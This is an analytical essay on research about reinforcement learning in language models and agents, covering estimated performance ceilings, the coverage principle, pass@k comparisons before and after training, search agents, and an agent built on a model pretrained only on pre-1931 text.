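Researchers can estimate reinforcement learning's ceiling if the training runs are long enough. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first half of the run and estimated a ceiling of 64.5%. The second half closely followed the curve. But the estimate depends heavily on the formula used to fit the curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% from the same data, and 74% when they left out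 more of the early results.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Its fitted curves predicted performance in mathematics reliably up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning, where progress was noisier. Software agents both code and plan, so their ceilings are probably harder to estimate than those of mathematics models.

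The ceiling, A, also depends on the training method. In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A therefore estimates the practical limit for one method.

A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-weight model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. The ranking effect predicts this, but the two models differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

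The chess runs isolate the effect of pretraining on what RL can reach, at least for one model size. Ten RL runs on 20-million-parameter models lasted long enough to start levelling off, and Shen and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation between them. Because the models were the same size and had the same SFT and RL, the nearly fourfold difference is good evidence that pretraining affects the practical limit. Doing the same for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times more RL compute per run.

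This doesn't show that the least-pretrained of these models could never have passed 12%. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. It trained differently from these models and used search to choose its moves, but it shows that good chess doesn't require pretraining on human games. Shen and colleagues think that language models still need pretraining, because an untrained model has so many possible outputs that it would almost never earn a reward.

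### A good answer needs some probability

RL can only reward answers that the model produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this intuition into a measure of how well pretraining has prepared a model for later training:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a question, y is an answer drawn from a reference source π, such as an expert, and π̂ is the base model. Cov_N is the share of reference answers that the base model is at least N times less likely to give than the reference source is, so a lower value means better coverage. If an expert gives an answer 20% of the time and the base model gives it 0.1% of the time, the base model is 200 times less likely to give it. The base model covers that answer for N = 1,000 but not for N = 100.

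The simplest use of this is Best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap between Best-of-N and the reference source is roughly proportional to Cov_N, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to do well. For RL, they don't prove the same result and say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

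The argument that more pretraining raises what reinforcement learning (RL) can reach rests largely on RL's need for at least one success to learn from. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem may need 10,000 or more attempts at it for stable training. Most RL runs make 8 or 16 attempts per problem.

Fine-tuning can also give a model coverage. Chen, Gao and Wu took a very weak model with 0.5 billion weights, fine-tuned it on several worked solutions to each problem, and then made more attempts per problem during RL. Its success rate on 200 held-out problems rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, while RL without the worked solutions reached only 3.5%. Stronger models had written some of the solutions, so this is partly distillation. Even so, poor coverage in a base model doesn't by itself set a hard limit.

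The chess study shows that RL can sometimes find the right answer when the base model gives it only a small probability, but not reliably. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often than on easy ones.

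Lower loss usually comes with better coverage, but not always. In a small experiment on finding paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that coverage sometimes got worse while the model's predictions were still improving on average. Loss is an average over all the text, so it can fall even as the model assigns less probability to its least likely answers, which coverage depends on. Loss may therefore not predict the results of RL as well elsewhere as it did in chess.

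### How much does a model need to have seen?

The coverage theory assumes that the pretraining data already contain good answers to the task. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested what happens when the data contain few or none. They generated arithmetic word problems and could control the number of steps separately from the setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

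They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens. Most of the problems came from one setting and took 2 to 20 steps. A small share came from another setting and took only two steps. They varied that share and gave every model the same RL on 200,000 problems, half from each setting, with up to 20 steps.

When 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the less familiar setting, RL failed to teach the models to solve problems there. With 1%, RL worked even for 20-step problems, although the model had seen only two-step problems in that setting during pretraining. When the model had seen enough data from the setting, RL raised pass@128 by up to 60 percentage points. RL could evidently combine simple skills into longer solutions only when the model had already learned those skills in pretraining.

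This is a causal result, because only the pretraining data changed. The 1% threshold is harder to apply to real models. Here, 1% was about 100 million tokens, while 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining would be 55 billion. The experiment doesn't show whether RL needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. If it needs a certain number, a large pretraining run could include enough examples for thousands of skills.

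In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of up to 10 steps and varied the difficulty of the RL problems. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, slightly beyond what the model had learned, also improved pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 steps. On problems of up to 10 steps, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. How much RL can extend a model's capability therefore depends partly on choosing problems that the model can solve occasionally.

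They also used part of the RL compute for mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 steps. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A developer can therefore improve the starting point for RL without repeating all of pretraining, so a stronger base model needn't be larger or more expensive.

### What DeepSeek found with a smaller base

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides a comparison at a much larger scale. It describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base using RL without SFT. During training, the model's pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model already solved some of the problems, so RL had successes to build on. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. That is a much smaller share than the chess law would suggest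 for a large budget, although nobody knows whether the law holds at this scale.

DeepSeek also tried large-scale RL on a smaller model, with 32 billion weights. That model scored 47.0% on the same contest, 31 points below R1-Zero, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed. The gap fits the idea that a stronger base model gets more out of RL. But the two base models differed in much more than the amount of pretraining, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the chess experiment.

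The 47.0% from RL was not the smaller model's limit either. A 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's outputs instead. DeepSeek concluded that small models improve more through distillation from a strong model than through large-scale RL. The base model limited what RL could achieve much more than it limited what the model could learn from a teacher, which itself came from a stronger base.

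### From chess to tool use

In a chess puzzle, as in an agent's task, the model acts, the environment responds, and the reward comes only at the end. If anything, good coverage should matter more for agents, because a software repair can take dozens of actions and a random sequence of them almost never fixes anything. I therefore expect the direction of the chess result to hold for agents, even if the numbers change.

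Chess puzzles also differ from agent tasks in important ways. One wrong move ends a puzzle, while an agent can often notice a mistake and correct it. Chess requires no knowledge of the world, and a program can check every move exactly. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers to predict how language models behave.

The biggest difference may be in the pretraining data. The chess models were pretrained on chess games and then trained with reinforcement learning on chess positions, and the mathematics model was pretrained mostly on mathematical text. An agent's base model is pretrained mainly on text that has little to do with calling tools. More of that text might lower its average loss without making it a much better agent, while a small amount of code or agent trajectories might help a lot. NVIDIA's tests fit this explanation, since the best predictor of software repair scores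 was how well a base model predicted an agent's actions.

None of these RL experiments varied the pretraining of a tool-using agent. Khatri and colleagues leave both agents and the effect of pretraining compute to future work. Qin, Huang and colleagues tested one model as a software agent at successive stages of pretraining, but they did not apply RL at each stage, so RL might have narrowed or widened the gaps they found.

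Olmo 3 would suit the missing experiment because its developer has published versions from throughout pretraining. Researchers could give five of these versions the same SFT and then the same RL on software repairs. If each RL run took as many GPU-hours as Together AI's, the five runs would take about 46,000, or roughly 4% of what the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 needed for pretraining. To estimate ceilings as well as rankings, researchers would have to continue the runs until the scores levelled off, which could take many times more GPU-hours.

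## Does reinforcement learning teach an agent anything new?

In mathematics and short programming problems, RL mostly makes a model succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally. The evidence for tool-using agents is less clear. After RL, agents often complete tasks that they had previously failed in all of their 16 or 64 attempts, but that is too few attempts to tell whether the model lacked the ability or rarely showed it. On long tasks, this distinction matters less than it seems, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can make an agent that almost always failed likely to succeed.

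If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, a developer could estimate roughly how well a base model could perform after RL by giving it a thousand attempts at each problem. If RL also adds abilities, this test would underestimate what the trained agent can do.

### A thousand attempts without training

Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University ran this kind of test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, comparing models before and after RL with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the RL-trained models came from other groups.

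| Field | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, for example, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. Only the mathematics comparisons used true base models, since the starting models for programming had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length.

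The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it at several points on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| RL updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
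| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 updates raised pass@1 on new problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 updates raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and lowered pass@256 on the new problems by another 4 points. Much of the later loss therefore seems to come from training too long on 2,000 problems, which a larger problem set might avoid.

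RL can raise average pass@1 and lower average pass@256 if it makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. Suppose it raises the chance of solving one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers the chance of solving another from 1% to 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because the model usually fails to solve the second problem even in 256 attempts. The chess study found a milder effect, with pass@16 nearly flat during RL.

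Yue and colleagues also checked which problems the models solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

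Lucky guesses account for some of the base models' successes in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To address this, the researchers removed the easily guessed AIME problems and read the successful solutions to the hardest of the rest. They found valid reasoning for five of the six base-model successes they could judge.

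Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out, although its method is sound. The starting models also caught up in programming, which is better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

In the study, six RL methods, each applied to the same 7-billion-weight model, reached a pass@1 of 24% to 28% on the new competition problems, while the base model's pass@256 was 69%. RL could therefore still improve these models a lot, even if it only made their existing abilities reliable.

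### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's average score can stay flat while the set of problems it solves changes greatly. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models question by question and allowed up to 16,384 attempts. The paper mainly studied ProRL, a method for continuing RL much longer than usual. ProRL limits how far the model can drift from a reference version and periodically resets that reference, which keeps the model from settling on a few kinds of answer too early.

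Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced ProRL in a 2025 paper, claiming in the title that it "expands reasoning boundaries". Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so rivals did not run this test. The table shows how many questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall each model solved at least once.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
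|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion weights) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The difference could easily be due to chance for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but not for ProRL. However, ProRL version 1 raised average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics tests from 54.5% to 65.4%.

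The starting models probably solved some of the lost questions by guessing. RL made the models' final answers much less varied, and a model with more varied answers will hit more correct ones by accident. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 83.3%. That is a difference of three problems on a test where random guessing would almost certainly find every answer in that many attempts. But guessing can't explain the losses in programming, where ProRL version 1 gained 16 problems and lost 37.

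Some apparent gains from RL also disappear once the checker accepts the starting model's format. Asked for the prime factors of 561, the starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", while the checker expected only the right-hand side. The ProRL model had been trained on these puzzles and had learned the format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and converted such answers before marking them; otherwise, a difference in format could have counted as a new ability.

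Whether an ability counts as new or just rare also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow. In one puzzle task, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The table shows the share of puzzles solved at least once in two versions of this task.

| Attempts | Hard set, before RL | Hard set, ProRL | 20 points, before RL | 20 points, ProRL |
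|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| 16 | 58.2% | 100% | 4.4% | 100% |
| 512 | 94.1% | 100% | 36.6% | 100% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% | 100% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 90.1% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that RL preserved an ability on the hard set and expanded one on the 20-point set. Yet the curves look much the same, and the starting model was still improving on the 20-point set when the test ended. With another few thousand attempts, it might have reached 100% there too. Someone who tried each model only once would have seen a jump from 0% to 88% and could reasonably have called the ability new.

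Other puzzles fit the categories better. In one about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. In another puzzle, boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, having solved 49.2% to the starting model's 34.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could do the separate parts of such a puzzle but rarely got them all right together.

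In principle, RL doesn't have to make a model lose any abilities. The paper proves that an ideal update, applied separately to each question, would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@k would never fall for any number of attempts. Real training differs from this ideal, probably because the model sees only a few attempts per question and an update for one question also changes its answers to others. Better methods could therefore reduce the losses seen with current ones.

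Imitation can widen the range of problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, an RL method, on the same mathematics dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL version scored 40.8% and the SFT version 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT version scored 66.9%, the starting model 63.2%, and the RL version 55.2%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation similarly raised mini-coder's pass@100 in software repair.

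### Agents that search

None of these tests let the model use tools, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the results might differ for agents. When a model writes a solution alone, nearly everything it tries comes from habits it learned in pretraining. An agent also receives search results and error messages, which can lead it into situations it would not have reached by itself.

*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, gives the clearest sign of this. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, which already worked as an agent, to search document collections. In one task, the agent answers biomedical questions with short reports, and a grader scores each report by how many of the expected facts it contains. Three rounds of RL raised the average score from 66.0 to 85.0.

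The team then compared the best scores from several attempts, and the trained agent's best of two was higher than the starting model's best of sixteen. These figures are averages of graded scores, so the trained agent may only be including a few more facts in most reports. The paper therefore goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the trained agent solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in sixteen.

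Sixteen attempts are also too few to rule out that the starting model would have caught up with more. On the hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL had a higher success rate with one attempt than its starting model had with 512, but the starting model reached 100% with 2,048.

Databricks also trained a version on BrowseComp-Plus, which resembles BrowseComp but uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Of the practice questions that GLM-4.5-Air had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once. The team had left these questions out of training, so the agent had not memorised their answers.

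Part of that figure is probably luck, because running the untrained model another 16 times would also have solved some of these questions. If each question had a 3% chance of being solved per attempt, another 16 attempts would solve about 39% of them. The team doesn't report such a rerun. The trained agent also solved every time a third of the questions that GLM-4.5-Air had solved only sometimes, and luck is less likely to explain that result.

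*KARL* is more informative about what the agent learned. When the record of a search grows too long, the harness prompts the model to summarise it, and the team included this step in the RL training. The team then ran tests in which one model searched and either the same model or a different one wrote the summaries.

| Searcher | Summaries by GLM-4.5-Air | Summaries by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
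| GLM-4.5-Air | 44% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the summariser added 10 points, while replacing only the searcher added 2, so most of the improvement came from better choices about what to keep in the summaries. GLM-4.5-Air could already write summaries, but RL taught it which details a later search would need. Training on ordinary text does little to teach this.

### When the second search depends on the first

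Pass@k counts attempts but not how much an agent may do in each one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, add that second quantity. Their metric, pass@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may use the tool up to T times. They estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded:

pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

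C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success.

Counting tool calls matters because some searches depend on the results of earlier ones. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for the director. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do both, however many attempts it gets, although it might guess the name or already know the answer.

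The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, rewarding correct answers. This model had already learned to follow instructions, so the study doesn't test a raw base model. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on one example solution to each question. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts. Where searching was allowed, the models could search up to five times per attempt.

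| Questions | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained through RL | Lost through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons (two independent searches) | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper's main finding is that RL "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" on chained searches, based on a rise from 77 to 81 questions solved. Only six questions changed, five for the better and one for the worse. If RL made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (exact sign test). Even with no change in the agent, a question with a 1% chance of success per attempt would be solved in exactly one of two 64-attempt runs about half the time.

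Other figures in the paper also weaken the claim. RL gained five questions and lost one on comparisons too, where no search depends on another. With only one search allowed, which made chaining impossible, the starting model still solved 67 of the chained questions and the RL-trained model solved 71, the same four-question advantage. One search may have been enough so often because each question came with only ten paragraphs to search. The count was also unstable, since a version of the agent saved 150 updates earlier solved 78.

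RL lowered pass@1 on chained questions from 36.3% to 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as trading reliability for a wider range. A simpler possibility is that RL made the agent's attempts more varied, which raising the randomness of its output might have done without any training. In 64 attempts per question, the agent produced about 45 different sequences of searches after RL, compared with 40 before. The researchers say testing other levels of randomness is among the most important next steps.

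Their comparison of RL with SFT is stronger. On chained searches, the RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the SFT-trained agent did not, and the reverse happened once (p ≈ 0.02). SFT reduced the number of different search sequences to about 15 per question, so the agent had apparently learned one narrow routine from scripted examples. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues found instead that SFT widened the range. SFT can probably narrow or widen the range, depending on how varied and informative the examples are.

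Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL shifts probability towards strategies the model already had, without adding many new ones. This is close to the view they set out to reject. In the five questions gained, the starting model typically ran a sensible first search and then a poor second one. The trained agent more often copied the right name from the first result into the next query.

### What the tool adds by itself

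Access to the search tool made a much larger difference in this study than RL did. Without search, the starting model solved 3 of the 100 chained questions in 64 attempts. It solved 67 with one search and 77 with five, while RL raised the number solved by four.

Lin and Xu give a formal version of this point in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025). They compare a model that only writes text with a model that can also call an external program, such as a Python interpreter. For some family of problems and some threshold ε, they prove that

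supp_ε(text only) ⊂ supp_ε(with tool),

where supp_ε is the set of solutions that a model produces with a probability above ε. The set with the tool contains everything in the other set and something more.

For example, if a model multiplies two 50-digit numbers by writing the roughly 100 digits of the result itself, and gets each digit right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right in about 0.6% of attempts. With an interpreter, it only has to write one short line of code.

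The theorem means that a base model's pass@k without tools is not a limit on an agent that has them. It doesn't show that RL adds abilities, because it compares having a tool with not having one, and the base model may gain just as much from the same tool. It also shows only that there are problems where a tool makes this difference, not that they are common in an agent's work.

### Fifty steps in a row

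Whether RL teaches something new matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently. If RL raises the success rate per step from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing changes like this:

| Steps | At 90% per step | At 99% per step | Attempts needed for an even chance at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 1 |
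| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 2 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60.5% | 135 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 13.4% | about 980 million |

The improvement at each step is the same in both tasks, but researchers who gave the model 1,024 attempts at each task before training would draw different conclusions about RL. The model would almost certainly succeed at least once on the 50-step task, so they would say that RL had only made an existing ability more reliable. It would never succeed on the 200-step task, so they would say that RL had taught it something new.

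Making many attempts is also a poor substitute for reliability in real work. Someone can run an agent a thousand times and keep the best result only if each run is cheap, an automatic check can recognise success, and failed runs do no harm. These conditions may hold for an agent that repairs software with good tests, but not for one that sends emails or moves money.

The calculation exaggerates the effect, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its errors is effectively 95% accurate per step, so it finishes 50 steps about 8% of the time instead of 0.5%. RL can improve this ability to recover, as the office agents in OPENFORGE RL showed. RL can also shorten the task. In successive rounds of *KARL*'s training data for BrowseComp-Plus, the median search fell from 50 steps to 20. At 90% per step, that change alone would raise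 the success rate from 0.5% to 12%.

Long tasks also make RL harder to start, because an agent that almost never finishes a task has almost no successes to reward. Developers can begin with shorter tasks and move to longer ones as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments support this approach.

### What this means for a cap

A base model's pass@k is not a hard limit, even when the model knows the task format. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. With unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, so a limit is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. ProRL exceeded one such limit. Its starting model left about 10% of the 20-point colouring puzzles unsolved after 4,096 attempts, and ProRL solved all of them within eight.

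This refutation is narrow because it concerns one kind of puzzle and a starting model that had already learned from R1. The researchers also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which may have put some solutions out of the starting model's reach. In most of their tests, the model trained with RL solved very few problems that the starting model had not solved in thousands of attempts. Pass@k at a large k therefore works fairly well as a rule of thumb for short problems. It fails for long agent tasks because a base model may not finish one in any practical number of attempts.

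The agent results mainly concern the practical limit. Training can clearly raise GLM-4.5-Air's score on biomedical reports above 66.0, and perhaps above 85.0, since scores were still rising after the third round. Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 questions with a single GPU, so their result of 81 out of 100 is weak evidence of what a larger budget would achieve.

Neither agent study tests the ranking effect, because each trained only one model. The ranking effect doesn't depend on whether RL teaches anything new. A stronger base model gives RL more abilities to work with, whether RL only makes those abilities reliable or also combines them into new ones.

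## Can later training or tools supply what a base model lacks?

Later training and tools can supply much of what a base model lacks, but some things are easier to supply than others. A search tool can supply missing facts once the model has learned to search. Programming skill takes training, and a weakly pretrained model gains little of it even from 100,000 examples. Developers can also mid-train a base model published by someone else, which can raise their agents' scores by several points.

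### An agent whose base model had read almost nothing written after 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) pretrained a language model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they pretrained a second model of the same design, using the same amount of computing power, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages that includes some code.

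The researchers first tested how well such models could program without fine-tuning. They put a few example Python functions in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Models trained on the old text solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, and every correct program they wrote was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places forward. The model wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

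A developer who goes by ricdomolm, apparently the Olmedo who made mini-coder, then turned both 13-billion-parameter models into software agents by training them on the same 100,000 trajectories of software repairs. The models read the files and error messages in the trajectories but were trained to predict only the agent's own words and commands. Both agents then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in the mini-SWE-agent harness. ricdomolm reports the 1930 model's results in *talkie-1930-coder* and its twin's in *talkie-web-coder*.

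| Pretraining text | Tasks solved in each run | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Modern web pages | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

The web model leads by 1.27 points, or fewer than six tasks, and most of that lead comes from one good run. The standard error of the difference is √(0.69²/5 + 1.04²/3), or about 0.67 points. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from a lead of about 0.8 points for the 1930 model to a lead of 3.4 points for the web model. Of the 56 ways to split the eight runs into groups of five and three, seven produce a gap at least this large in either direction, so a gap of this size would appear about one time in eight if the pretraining text made no difference.

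One reading is that the subject matter of pretraining hardly mattered. The two kinds of base model scored very differently on HumanEval, yet after the same fine-tuning they repaired almost the same number of real bugs. The abilities they shared may have been more useful to an agent than their differences. Levine and colleagues found that the 1930 model performed similarly to its twin in basic language understanding and numeracy, and an agent needs both to follow a problem description and keep track of its own work.

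The 1930 model was also at a disadvantage because software had transcribed its training text from scanned pages, with many errors. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The transcription errors make the small gap between the two agents more striking. Some later text passed the date filter, since the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, but its weak HumanEval results suggest that this text included little or no code.

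Alternatively, both agents may have been too weak for the comparison to show much. An agent that solves 20 of 446 tasks is probably solving the easiest ones, where the problem description nearly states the fix and knowledge of software adds little. The gap could also be large in relative terms, since at the upper end of the interval the web model would solve about 75% more tasks than the 1930 model.

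The experiment is also a modest test of how the subject matter of pretraining data affects results, because it compares old text with FineWeb, which is general modern web text. Developers of coding models add large amounts of source code to pretraining, and a base model trained on millions of programs might have done much better.

### Far below much smaller models

Both 13-billion-weight agents score far below agents built from smaller models.

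| Agent | Weights | Training trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 1930 model | 13 billion | 100,000 | 4.5% |
| From its web twin | 13 billion | 100,000 | 5.8% |
| mini-coder | 1.7 billion | 400,000 | 18.6% |
| SWE-Lego | 8 billion | 18,000 | 42.2% |

The mini-coder agent used the same harness and learned from the same type of task, but from four times as many trajectories. The extra trajectories are unlikely to be the main reason for its lead, because *SWE-Lego* describes an agent that solved 42.2% of the tasks after being trained from Qwen3-8B by SFT alone, on fewer than a fifth as many trajectories as the talkie agents. Its developers validated the trajectories and excluded the mistakes in them from what the model learned to imitate. Better examples may therefore explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 points.

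The amount of pretraining is a more likely explanation. Both smaller agents started from Qwen3 models, which Alibaba says it pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times talkie's total. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, even the 1.7-billion-weight model took about 18 times as much compute to pretrain as talkie.

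The Qwen3 models differ from talkie in more than the amount of text. Their pretraining included far more code and mathematics, and Alibaba had already trained the versions used here to follow instructions. A third twin with talkie's design and amount of compute, but with source code as half of its pretraining text, would help separate these explanations. If its agent solved 15% of the tasks, the subject matter of the text would clearly matter. If it stayed near 6%, the amount of pretraining would be the better explanation.

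The 1930 model could score higher than 4.48%. Attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens in testing, half the length allowed in training, so longer repairs may have failed because they ran out of tokens. Nobody has reported applying RL to the agent either. By the coverage principle, fine-tuning has made some correct repairs likely enough for RL to find and reinforce them. Still, the agent would have to solve more than nine times as many tasks to reach 42%.

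The experiment also shows how much fine-tuning can do without relevant pretraining. Olmedo puts mini-coder's 400,000 trajectories at about 5.5 billion tokens. If the talkie trajectories are about as long, they contain about 1.4 billion tokens, or half a percent of the model's pretraining tokens. From this data, a model that could previously write only one-line programs learned to use a command line, navigate a modern code project and occasionally repair it. Its final score is close to the 4.0% that Qwen3 4B Instruct achieved in the same harness before any of mini-coder's training.

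### What a search tool replaces

A small model can't store as many facts as a large one, but an agent with a search tool can look up many of the facts it needs. Whether that makes up for a weaker base model depends on how well the agent searches and on what it has to do with the results.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba compared search agents with general models that had the same kinds of tools, including web search, a page reader and a Python interpreter. The table includes WebExplorer-8B, a small agent trained specifically for web research. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant, which often take several steps to answer. Frames requires the agent to combine facts from different sources, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many subjects.

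| System | Weights | BrowseComp | GAIA (text only) | Frames | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with tools | 30 billion | 0.5% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B with tools | 235 billion | 2.3% | 45.6% | – | 20.0% |
| WebExplorer-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% | 50.0% | 75.7% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 30.0% | 63.1% | 83.7% | 29.8% |

WebExplorer-8B scored almost seven times as high on BrowseComp as a general model with nearly 30 times as many weights. The larger model surely stores more facts, but BrowseComp rewards persistent searching, and the general models tested apparently didn't search persistently even though they had the tools.

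The order reverses on Humanity's Last Exam, where the 235-billion-weight model leads by 2.7 points. To answer an expert's question, an agent often has to understand the page it finds and reason from it, and an 8-billion-weight model may be worse at both. The lead is small, and the scores come from different testers, since Su and colleagues ran the Qwen models themselves but took WebExplorer's scores from earlier publications. Even so, the small agent's large advantage in searching didn't carry over to expert questions.

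An agent can benefit from search without special training. In Zhai and colleagues' study, a search tool helped an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model far more than RL did, but the model had to search only ten paragraphs per question. On the open web, an agent has to write good queries and choose among millions of pages, so its skill at searching matters much more.

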